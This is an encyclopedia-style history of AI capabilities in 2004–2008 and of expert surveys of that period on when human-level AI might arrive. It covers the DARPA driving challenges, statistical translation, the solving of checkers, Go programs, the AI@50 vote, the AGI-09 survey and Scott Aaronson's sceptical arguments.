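# How Far AI Was from General Intelligence in 2004–2008: Judgements Then and Since

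## What AI could do in 2004–2008, and what "general intelligence" meant

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Researchers usually date it from a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, whose organisers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Fifty years later, no machine came close to doing so. Between 2004 and 2008, most people in the field worked on one kind of task at a time. The few who still asked when a machine would match a person at every kind of task gave answers ranging from ten years to never.

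Some of that spread came from different readings of what the machines of the day could do. Some of it came from the words.

### What people meant by the goal

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as translation or chess. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical adult can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn and reason across many kinds of task. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

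People at the time conflated these. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 project, said in 2006 that he had hoped it would make substantial progress on human-level AI, and that it had not. The journalist Bradbury, in *It's a no-brainer*, explained McCarthy's term as meaning machines that "really have a mind". McCarthy's own sign of success was more practical. He wanted a machine that could answer people's questions about the consequences of a policy, personal or national. This is a different requirement from the Turing test, though Bradbury took it for a description of that test. A machine could predict the effects of a tax cut better than any ministry and still be immediately recognisable as a machine. Stock replies might also keep a judge unsure for a few minutes, even if the program producing them were useless for an adult's job.

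AGI differs from both. A system that learned dozens of unrelated skills, each to the standard of a ten-year-old, would be general without being human-level. So two people who agreed on every fact about the computers of 2006 could still give dates decades apart for reaching "the goal". At a conference that year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a date for a machine that passes the Turing test, while McCarthy gave one for human-level AI, so their dates cannot be compared directly.

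People could also measure progress either by the list of skills that machines had mastered or by how many different things a single system could do. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it added chess to the list but made almost no progress on breadth. Brock Brower, a writer on AI who helped to plan the 2006 conference, told Bradbury that chess was the only thing Deep Blue could do, and called it an "idiot savant". The achievements of 2004–2008 look impressive as a list of skills but slight when judged by breadth, and much of the disagreement about how far AI was from general intelligence arose because people used different measures.

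### Driverless cars

AI advanced most clearly in driving during this period. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified and two withdrew before the start. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to the other thirteen. The one that got farthest left the road on a mountain switchback at mile 7.4 and got stuck on a bank of earth. A football-sized rock stopped another. One got completely tangled in wire, and one kept detecting bushes beside the road, backing up and correcting itself until it could go no farther.

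DARPA ran the race again in October 2005 over a new course of 132 miles, with the prize doubled. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that five vehicles covered the whole distance, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. Of the twenty-three starters, twenty-one got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

Most of the change in those eighteen months was in software. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, emphasised probabilistic reasoning and machine learning, in which a program improves its performance from data. Stanley's lasers measured the shape of the ground, but only out to about 26 metres, too short a distance for avoiding obstacles at speed. The car's camera covered much more ground but could not measure shape. So the software learned from the patch of ground directly ahead that the lasers had shown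 to be clear. It recorded the patch's colours and textures in the camera image and marked similar-looking ground farther off as drivable. It repeated this ten times a second, so its standard for what looked like road changed with the terrain. According to *Toward Robotic Cars*, a later review by Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, the method added up to 200 metres of range and let the car travel safely at almost 40 miles per hour.

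In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest from the desert, which had no traffic, to streets on a former air force base, where eleven driverless finalists shared the road with about fifty cars driven by people. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes the winner, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss from Carnegie Mellon University and its industrial partners. Six vehicles completed the 85-kilometre course, three of them without human intervention. Boss took four hours and ten minutes. DARPA called the day proof that autonomous urban driving could become a reality.

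That is a fair claim about feasibility, but a reader in 2007 could easily have read more into it. Thrun, whose team came second, judged in *Toward Robotic Cars* that the races were far simpler than everyday driving and that the systems were still far too unreliable for practical use. DARPA had given the teams maps of the course, with speed limits and the rules for each intersection, and none of the races included the slow changes that drivers meet on real roads, such as new lanes and construction sites.

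### Recognising things

Boss's software contained almost nothing about what a car is. It classified any object in a lane or parking lot as a vehicle if the object had moved within a short window of time, regardless of its appearance. It did not classify an object as a vehicle if the object had not moved in that time, so Boss waited just as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. During the qualifying runs it backed off a kerb, raised a cloud of dust, classified the dust as a solid obstacle, and spent about a minute turning its wheels back and forth. Urmson and colleagues concluded that human-level urban driving would need a much richer representation of the world than lanes, obstacles and moving rectangles.

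The team chose this design deliberately. Lasers and radar measure distance and speed directly, and the team thought these measurements mattered more for the race than camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret. The choice was sensible, but it also suggests how limited computer vision was in 2007, since a well-funded team that was free to use any method preferred to do without identifying objects. Consumer products were similarly limited. Bradbury noted that some digital cameras used AI to steady the picture but could not identify what was in it.

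Urmson and colleagues tested Boss over 3,000 kilometres, against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations. They also gave a warning that is relevant to nearly every result of these years: it is too easy to "teach to the test" and build a system that passes every scenario but fails in a varied world. To counter this, they had other cars interact with Boss in unscripted traffic, though they did not claim that this guaranteed anything.

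### Translation

For decades, programmers had built translation software by writing rules for replacing and reordering words. The rival, statistical approach uses a very large number of documents that exist in two languages to estimate which phrases in one match which phrases in the other, then looks for the most probable English version of a new sentence. When Google first entered the annual evaluation of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Franz Och, a research scientist at the company, explained in *The machines do the translating* (Och, 2005) that its system learned its model automatically from such parallel texts, while many commercial products relied on large sets of handwritten rules.

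In the test, each system translated 100 Arabic and 100 Chinese newswire articles. The scoring method, BLEU, counts the runs of words that a translation shares with professional translations (four for each article here) and gives a score from 0 to 1. On the track where all entrants could use the same body of training data, Google came first in both languages, with 0.5131 for Arabic and 0.3531 for Chinese (NIST, 2005). The commercial firm Systran scored 0.1079 and 0.1471.

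BLEU measures overlap in wording with four human translations, so a score of 0.51 does not mean that half the sentences were right. A correct sentence scores badly if it uses words that none of the four translators chose. NIST noted that BLEU generally ranks systems in the same order as human judges do, but cannot detect fine differences between good translations. It also noted that the evaluation results did not indicate how the systems would perform in actual use. All the articles came from two news agencies. It is safe to conclude that, on news text, systems that learned from examples had beaten most of the alternatives by a wide margin without any account of what the sentences meant.

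### Checkers and Go

The field's most complete success was in games. In July 2007, *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a proof that checkers (draughts) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and computers had been working on the problem since 1989, with one long break.

The proof worked from both ends of the game. Working backwards, the computers solved every position with one piece on the board, where the result is obvious, then used those results to solve every position with two pieces, and so on up to ten. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions. Working forwards, a second set of programs searched from the opening until each line of play reached the database. Part of this search used a standard technique called alpha–beta, which drops any line of play already known to be worse than an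 alternative. If each position offers $b$ moves and the program looks $d$ moves ahead, there are roughly $b^d$ positions to examine, but in the best case alpha–beta examines only about $b^{d/2}$. With ten moves per position and a depth of twenty, that best case reduces 10²⁰ positions to 10¹⁰. The forward search for the whole proof examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

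Faster machines also mattered. The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the database for eight pieces. In 2001 the team could do the same work in a month.

By then programs also outplayed every human at chess, Othello and Scrabble. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from this history that early researchers had tried to copy the way people play but struggled to capture human knowledge in a program, and that heavy search with very little knowledge of the game worked better. That lesson holds where the rules are exact and a computer can list every legal move, but it offers little help with the barrel in the road.

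Go was harder than checkers because each position allows far more moves and nobody had found a good way to score an unfinished game, which alpha–beta requires. From about 2005 programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays a great many games from the current position to the end, partly at random, and spends more of its time on the first moves that tend to win. On 7 August 2008 a program of this type called MoGo, running on 800 processors of a borrowed supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim by a point and a half with a nine-stone handicap, an enormous head start. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Beats Pro at U.S. Go Congress* (2008) called the win historic and quoted Kim's estimate of the program's strength as "two or maybe three dan", the level of a strong amateur. Later that year another program, Crazy Stone, won with an eight-stone handicap.

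### Conversation

Nothing comparable happened in conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the Turing test, went to the program that judges found most like a person, even if it was far from passing as human. The 2006 winner was Joan, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, and Bradbury put the award at £1,000. A separate £50,000 prize for the first machine to pass the test outright still had no winner. Speech recognition programs could turn speech into text but could not discuss what was said.

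Checkers proved easier to program than conversation, though people find conversation easier. James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organised the anniversary conference, made this point in The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006), saying that researchers "did some of the hard stuff early", while some of the easy stuff was almost impossible. He attributed this to the background knowledge that a person gathers over a lifetime. A program can play checkers without that knowledge but needs it for every sentence of a conversation, and in 2006 nobody knew how to give it to a machine.

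### What divided the field in 2006

The conference, AI@50, took place at Dartmouth from 13 to 15 July 2006, with five veterans of the original project among the speakers. The roughly three dozen presentations described real achievements, but also showed that researchers disagreed about how to proceed.

The oldest disagreement was about logic. In a logic-based system, the programmer states facts and rules as sentences in a formal language, and the machine deduces what follows. McCarthy still favoured this approach. Ronald Brachman defended the idea behind it, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture. He traced this idea to the proposal of 1956. David Mumford answered that probability had gradually displaced logic, which he called brittle, over the past fifty years, and Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over language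 processing because it works. Thrun gave Bradbury a simple example of why probability is needed. A pocket calculator adds four and four with complete certainty, but a robot can only guess where the road is, so its program needs a way to handle better and worse guesses.

The evidence in 2005 favoured probability over logic, since Stanley and Google's translator both relied on it. But a defender of logic could accept this and still point out that each system did only one thing, and that no one had shown that statistical methods could be used to reason about the consequences of a policy, which was McCarthy's own standard.

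Researchers also disagreed about whether AI should draw on psychology. Pat Langley argued that the field should return to studying how people think if it was to reach human-level AI. Others accepted any method that worked, whether or not it resembled human thinking. Peter Norvig of Google pointed to the huge store of text on the web and to translation between Arabic and English, which had become reasonably accurate although none of the researchers working on it spoke Arabic. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Norvig's example shows that a machine can do a particular job without imitating a person, but Langley's claim was about the whole range of human abilities, and no result of the period tested that claim.

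Researchers also worked on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Marvin Minsky had worked on them for his dissertation before 1956 but left them because he thought other approaches more promising. At AI@50, Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton, discussed more powerful networks, part of the research that grew into deep learning (the training of networks of many layers on data). Terry Sejnowski and Rick Granger thought recent findings about the brain were very suggestive for computer models. Outside the conference, Steven Furber at Manchester University was building hardware for a network of one million artificial neurons, slightly more than a bumblebee has. He told Bradbury that the human brain has around 100 billion, but that a large part of the problem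 was that nobody knew which networks to build, whatever their size.

The larger gap behind all of these was that the field had no general theory of intelligence or of learning in 2006, just as it had none in 1956. Nils Nilsson was cheerful about the variety of approaches and said that there are many routes to the summit. That is a good reason to fund several approaches at once, but a poor basis for estimating how far away general intelligence is. A person who does not know what general intelligence consists of cannot list the parts that are still missing or say how long each will take, so every forecast of the period had to find some way around this problem.

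### Why few researchers worked on it directly

The lack of a theory partly explains why so few people took on the whole problem. A graduate student could join a driving team or improve a translation score and have a result within a year, but nobody could say what a year's progress on general intelligence would look like. The subfields had also grown apart, each with its own methods, and they collaborated little.

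Commercial incentives also favoured simpler technology. Saul Haydon Rowe of Corpora, a company whose software read documents and judged whether they were favourable to a client, told Bradbury that much simpler technology than people imagined could solve many of the problems of the day. He spoke of delivering 80 per cent of what a fully conscious system would do. Bradbury thought the figure a little high, and judging by Joan and the barrel it was far too high, but the commercial reasoning does not depend on it, because a customer who wants press cuttings sorted does not need a conscious system.

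At AI@50, Minsky blamed the habits of the profession. He said that too many researchers did what was popular and published only their successes, and that AI could not become a science until it published its failures too. He wanted a few bright people to pursue their own ideas instead of their advisers', and complained that such students now went into business or law. This is one prominent researcher's opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the incentives, since an attempt at general intelligence in 2006 was very likely to fail and failures were hard to publish.

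Some researchers tried to build general intelligence anyway. In the 2000s they began calling their work artificial general intelligence, which distinguished it from the narrow work that the rest of the field had come to call AI.

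## What the surveys of 2005–2009 found

Opinion ranged widely across four surveys from these years. William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation asked 26 technology experts, whose median answer was 2085. At AI@50, 41 per cent of voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". In an online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein, about half of the 888 respondents gave a date before 2050. At AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people who worked directly on AGI, the median respondent saw an even chance by 2040.

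These forecasts are not directly comparable because the four groups answered different questions. Bainbridge's experts estimated when people would have the means to build a machine equivalent to a brain. The AI@50 voters estimated when a machine would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, Klein's respondents when AI would surpass people, and the AGI researchers when a machine would pass the Turing test. The gap between 2040 and "never" therefore comes partly from wording, partly from who happened to answer, and partly from disagreement about AI.

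AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, published a catalogue called *AI Timeline Surveys* in 2015. Its only entry from before the 2005–2009 surveys is Donald Michie's survey of 1972.

### Bainbridge's list of 76 inventions

*Survey of NBIC Applications* (Bainbridge, 2005) covered 76 predicted applications of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, rather than AI in particular. It was an appendix to one of a series of reports, which Bainbridge had helped to edit, on "converging technologies", the idea that these four fields would merge. Bainbridge drew up the list of applications and asked 26 contributors when each would arrive and how beneficial it would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. He reported median dates so that an occasional "never" would not distort them.

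One item was the year in which "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" for building machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median estimate, 2085, was the latest on the list. The experts gave the item a benefit score of 5.6, and only six of the other applications scored lower.

The same experts expected other kinds of AI sooner. They put 2025 on a personal database that would understand its user's emotions and act as an artificial intelligence adviser. They put brain-like machines much later, after a complete map of the brain's connections by 2050 and an account of beliefs, desires and intentions as well-defined computations by 2070. Each date is the median for a separate item, so perhaps no single expert had this sequence in mind. Still, the group seems to have expected brain-like machines to come out of brain science, and brain science to be slow.

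According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of the contributors to the reports worked on AI, and most came from government and national laboratories, universities and companies. One directed a division of behavioural and cognitive sciences, and another came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bainbridge published no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether the 26 answers fell within a decade of each other or ranged over two centuries. He wrote that nobody could expect accurate predictions, and that he wanted the contributors' professional judgement of how far there was still to go.

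### The vote at AI@50

People have often cited the AI@50 result, but for years they knew only a paraphrase of the question, "When will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", and two percentages. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* listed the number of voters as unknown. Müller and Bostrom (2016) then published part of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, having obtained them from the organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman. Müller had attended the conference and taken part.

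Participants voted live, with a wireless device, on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. On the first day they had to choose when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, and fourteen chose 26 to 50 years. Fifty chose more than 50 years, and another fifty chose "never".

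The phrase "every aspect" goes back to the conjecture of 1956, which Moor quotes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006). It works well as a slogan for a research programme, because nobody has to say when the programme is finished. It sets an extremely high bar as a forecasting question, because a machine that could do all the intellectual work of an adult but could not see why a joke was funny would fail.

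Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI, suggested in 2013 that some voters had counted consciousness as an aspect of intelligence. Many people have philosophical objections to the idea of a conscious machine, and a voter who shared them would choose "never" no matter how capable they expected machines to become. Muehlhauser guessed that far fewer people would have said "never" if the organisers had asked when AI would replace humans in almost all jobs.

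He was working from the paraphrase, but the fuller results support him. On the same day, the participants voted on when people would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. One vote was about the brain's basic operations, or mental steps, and the other was about its architecture, or how it organises control.

| Earliest date for | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
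|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) | 123 |
| Understanding the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate thought | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) | 89 |
| Understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) | 110 |

At least 22 of the fifty people who said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence nevertheless gave a date for knowing enough about the brain's architecture to simulate human thought in a machine. Thirteen fewer people voted on the architecture question than on the first question, and fifteen of those who did vote said "never". Even if all 28 of these people were among the original fifty, 22 remain. This assumes that everyone who voted on architecture had also voted on the first question. These 22 evidently thought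 that intelligence had some aspect beyond the thought that a machine could simulate. Nobody asked them what it was, but consciousness is the obvious candidate.

Bainbridge's wording avoided this problem because "functionally equivalent" concerns only what a machine does. An expert who thought only living brains could be conscious could still name a year. His item was also easier to satisfy because it required only the power and knowledge to build the machine, not a finished machine.

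However, the AI@50 voters were not optimists, even allowing for the wording. Excluding those who answered "never", 50 of the remaining 73 still chose more than fifty years, although the question asked for the earliest time. The phrase "every aspect" may have led some of them to choose later dates too. But Bainbridge's median, from a differently worded question and a different set of people, was eighty years away, so his typical expert would also have chosen "more than 50 years" at Dartmouth. The two surveys agree better than the headline figures of "2085" and "41 per cent never" suggest.

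Accounts of who voted differ. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the voters as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, while Muehlhauser objected that many were college students and not experts. Müller and Bostrom list many prominent researchers, including all the living participants of the 1956 project, along with DARPA-funded graduate students and a few theoreticians. Graduate students in AI know much more about the field than "college students" implies, though they had lived through fewer decades of disappointment than the veterans. Müller and Bostrom give only totals, so it is unknown whether the students voted differently.

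### Klein's 888 answers

In August 2007, Bruce Klein posted a one-question survey online: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" Klein then worked for Novamente, an AGI company, and for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* (2014), roughly half of the answers were dates before 2050.

Klein's survey had 888 respondents, more than five times as many as the other three surveys combined, but it is the least informative of the four. AI Impacts could establish only that the respondents were "friends" of some unspecified kind. A large sample reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from asking an unrepresentative group.

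Klein's result helps show that wording cannot explain all the differences between the surveys. Surpassing human intelligence is harder than matching it, so his question should have produced later dates than a question about human-level AI. Yet his respondents were far more optimistic than the AI@50 voters. Part of the reason may be that "surpass" is vague enough to cover a machine that beats people on most tests but fails badly on a few, whereas "every aspect", in the AI@50 question, rules such a machine out. The more likely explanation is that people who knew an AGI enthusiast, and cared enough to answer him, already expected AGI.

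### AGI-09: ranges instead of dates

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel ran the smallest and most careful of the surveys, questioning 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington, DC. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or carried out research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

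In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) adapted their method from a survey of climate scientists about aerosols. Each respondent considered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade child (about nine years old), doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond human intelligence. For each milestone, they gave a best estimate of when it would be reached and the years by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent chance of reaching it. The researchers followed up with individual questions.

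A range like this gives much more information than a single date. For the Turing test, the median answers were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. (The 2040 figure comes from the respondents' best estimates, which almost all of them seem to have treated as even odds.) So the typical respondent thought that a machine might pass within eleven years, but also saw a one in ten chance that it would take more than 66. Voters at AI@50 could not express such doubt, because each had to pick a single option.

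Individuals also differed a great deal. Elhefnawy (2010) pointed out in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post on the survey, that fifteen of the 21 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. Yet a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. Five of the 21 expected superhuman intelligence within twenty years, according to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post by destinyland on the technology site Slashdot.

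### Which milestone comes first

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. The median dates for an even chance of reaching each milestone roughly followed the order in which a person develops: 2030 for the third-grade child, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Nobel prize. Many individual respondents expected a different order, however, and gave Goertzel and colleagues good reasons for it.

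One respondent argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to hold its own in any conversation would be better than people at many things and would have to hide this to pass. Another said that the two milestones needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required the machine to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third saw no reason why a scientist should have a mind that gets bored, wanders off the task and cares about sexual attraction. One expert thought that better language processing might get a machine through the third-grade exam without making the machine as intelligent as a third-grader.

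These disagreements about what the milestones measure affect how one should read the headline date. Some respondents asked which Turing test was meant. The questioners told them to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery. That helped, but the task was still ambiguous. The machine might have to keep up an ordinary sociable conversation, or the judge might spend the hour probing for any human ability that shows up in text, including the ability to learn something new. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives reasons to think that the questioners had ordinary conversation in mind. The median of 2040 therefore combines dates for a fairly easy task with dates for a very hard one, in unknown proportions, so it is not safe to treat it as a date for human-level AI, though later summaries usually do.

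### What $100 billion a year would buy

Baum and his co-authors also asked the respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year. Although this would have been an enormous sum for such a small field, the respondents changed their predicted dates by only a few years.

Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable people, and that more funding would not increase their number. Several said that a very large increase in funding would slow progress, because scholars would turn to administration and making money, or because a rich field suppresses dissent. One thought researchers would have to build AGI with tools made from earlier tools, each of which would need time to mature whatever the budget. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation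 Computer Systems project.

A typing error weakens this result. The survey sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion instead of $100 billion, and answers based on the smaller figure don't show how much respondents thought $100 billion would change their dates.

Goertzel and colleagues thought the scepticism "very likely sincere", since the respondents were the people who would gain most from the funding. This argument is only partly convincing, because several respondents disliked the idea of a crash programme devoted to one approach and wanted modest sums for a variety of groups with different approaches. The conference was made up of such small groups, so most of the people there would have benefited from this policy, though they may well have been right about it.

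Most respondents favoured combining several techniques over relying on any one. No specific technique had strong support from more than a few of them, although probability theory had the most. So the group gave even odds of success by 2040 without having a particular design in mind.

### The argument over mid-century

In their magazine article, Goertzel and colleagues compared their results with those from AI@50 and Klein's survey, and found that all three agreed "in broad terms". They took the results to mean that significant numbers of interested and informed people thought AGI was likely to reach or surpass the human level "around the middle of this century", if not sooner. They acknowledged that this proved nothing about the future, but concluded that the belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe.

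A month later, a critic replied on the blog *Apocalyptic AI*, in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010). At AI@50, 41 per cent had said "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent had said "never", so the critic argued that 82 per cent thought human-level AI either impossible or a very long way off. The critic called the mid-century estimate drawn from this vote "simply without merit". The critic also argued that the AGI-09 figures did not support the estimate, because people who thought general intelligence out of reach would not have gone to a conference about building it. Even there, by the critic's count, nine of the 21 said that superhuman machines would never exist. The critic's own research had found few AI researchers who thought human-level machines likely any time soon.

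The critic is right on the main point. A large majority of voters at AI@50 did not expect human-level AI by mid-century, so it is odd to cite the vote in support of that date. The phrase "significant numbers", used by Goertzel and his co-authors, is literally true, since 23 people at AI@50 chose fifty years or less. But it also applies to the informed people who believed that human-level AI would never come, and there were more than twice as many of them.

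The figure of 82 per cent has its own weakness, however, because it combines people who thought the goal impossible with people who thought it distant. It is equally correct to say that 73 of the 123 voters, or 59 per cent, believed that machines would one day simulate every aspect of human intelligence. "More than 50 years" is also a very wide category, as the critic admitted. It grouped voters who had 2060 in mind, and so nearly agreed with the mid-century camp, with anyone who thought it would take a thousand years.

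Both sides agreed that the belief had become too common to ignore. The critic accepted this as a fact about contemporary culture, whether or not the machines were ever built.

### Who answers such surveys

AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic. People who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both reasons apply to the AGI-09 respondents, who also answered under their own names at a conference devoted to AGI. Nobody knows how many attendees declined to answer.

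Selection also skews gatherings of mainstream AI researchers toward doubters, just as it skews AGI conferences toward believers. A researcher who believed in 2006 that general intelligence was twenty years away had an excellent reason to leave machine translation and pursue it, while one who believed it was a century away had an excellent reason to stay. There is therefore no neutral group to consult, and as AI Impacts notes, the people who work closest to the problem probably know the most about it but are also the most likely to be biased.

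Muehlhauser also treated Bainbridge's respondents as enthusiasts for human-level AI, which seems doubtful. They were probably enthusiasts for technology, since they had contributed to reports on its convergence. But few of them worked on AI, and they expected the brain-equivalent machine to arrive later than anything else on the list and to do less good than almost everything else.

No survey between 2005 and 2009 put the same question to both kinds of researcher, which is the best way to separate the effect of wording from that of selection. Müller and Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, when they asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for an even chance of such machines was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Only 4 per cent of all respondents said that an even chance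 would never come. These results suggest that selection shifted the median date by about a decade, and that most of those who answered "never" at AI@50 did so because of the phrase "every aspect". But only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied, and those who thought the question silly had little reason to respond.

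## The view that human-level AI was many decades away or would never come

The hundred people who chose "more than 50 years" or "never" at AI@50 did not have to give reasons. Others who doubted that human-level AI was near did explain their views, and they made three different claims. Some held that no machine could ever match the human mind. Some held that the methods of the day would never produce human-level AI and that researchers would have to find new ones. Others held only that the work would take a very long time.

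Different evidence counts against each claim. A machine that could do every job an adult can do would, if built before 2300, refute anyone who had predicted a wait until then. It would refute a critic of the methods of 2008 only if it used those methods, and it would not refute a philosopher who says that such a machine merely simulates thinking. John Searle, the best-known philosopher of this kind, argued that running a program is not enough for a mind. Scott Aaronson and Douglas Hofstadter, who argued at length for a long wait, rejected Searle's view and thought human-level AI possible.

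Two veterans of the 1956 project gave shorter answers at AI@50, when the organisers asked them what AI would be like in 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to do more planning by then, and to incorporate feelings, but not to reach the human level. This is a fairly mild claim about speed, since it allows for success in 2060. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. The word "ever" suggests an objection in principle, but "very unlikely" implies that he did not think it impossible. Imagination is also one of the most demanding human abilities, and a machine could do most adult jobs with much less of it than More had.

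### Aaronson on Kurzweil's curves

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 people would merge with machines and upload their brains to computers. The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human machines transform life beyond recognition. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He granted that these changes were compatible with the laws of physics and might happen if humans survived long enough, but denied that they would happen "before 2045, or even 2300".

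Kurzweil had drawn exponential curves for transistor density, economic output, the resolution of brain scans and much else. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that an exponential curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, so the word "singularity" was a mathematical mistake. Aaronson defended Kurzweil on this point. As he understood it, the idea was that civilisation goes through exponential bursts and that the bursts themselves get shorter at an exponential rate. If the first burst lasts $T$ years and each later one lasts a fraction $r$ of the one before, then infinitely many bursts fit into

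$$T + rT + r^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

years. With a first burst of 100 years and $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, everything is over in 200.

Aaronson accepted Kurzweil's mathematics but thought that many exponential curves in technology had already flattened. Kurzweil knew that every such curve flattens eventually, but he expected the current ones to continue until they hit physical limits. Aaronson thought that the life of the average American had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, and that transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in the second period. Astronauts no longer went to the moon. Even computing showed signs of slowing, since single processors had stopped getting much faster. Further gains would come from running many processors in parallel, which helps little with many problems. He predicted that by most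 measures the twenty-first century would bring much less technological change than the twentieth.

This is good evidence against a law of general acceleration, which Kurzweil's argument required. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because one field can advance quickly while aircraft stay the same. The point about parallel processors also depends on the problem, and parallel machines turned out to handle neural network training well.

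Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, more than over the technologies themselves. This describes Aaronson and Kurzweil's disagreement well. Kurzweil saw steady progress in the same century where Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories". Aaronson admitted that emotion and experience coloured his view as much as Kurzweil's.

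### Aaronson's five reasons

Aaronson also gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. The most important, he said, was that researchers could not yet answer vastly easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He compared human-level AI to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Theorists can state that problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to ask what easier question comes first, and to avoid saying how long the hard one will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of those who tried earlier could say nothing useful about how far away a proof was.

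He also argued that the farther off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He did not claim to know what might discredit brain uploading, but he thought the lack of a known objection meant less the farther off the predicted date was. He doubted that many pre-1950 forecasts of the twenty-first century had aged well.

Aaronson had two further reasons. Other people were already thinking about the singularity, so he had less need to. He also gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If that total is $N$, a random person has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the first 5 per cent. The $n$th person to be born can therefore be 95 per cent confident that $n > 0.05N$, or $N < 20n$, which makes a future with thousands of times more people than the past look improbable.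 After considering the objections, he saw the argument as only a mild reason to be less optimistic.

The last reason was his own experience of AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed football-playing robots, which taught him "little about the nature of intelligence". At Berkeley he began working in machine learning. He saw a field that was making exciting progress but was nowhere near its final goal, and he found nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must be either failing or about to succeed. If forced to guess, he said, he thought human-level AI looked like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

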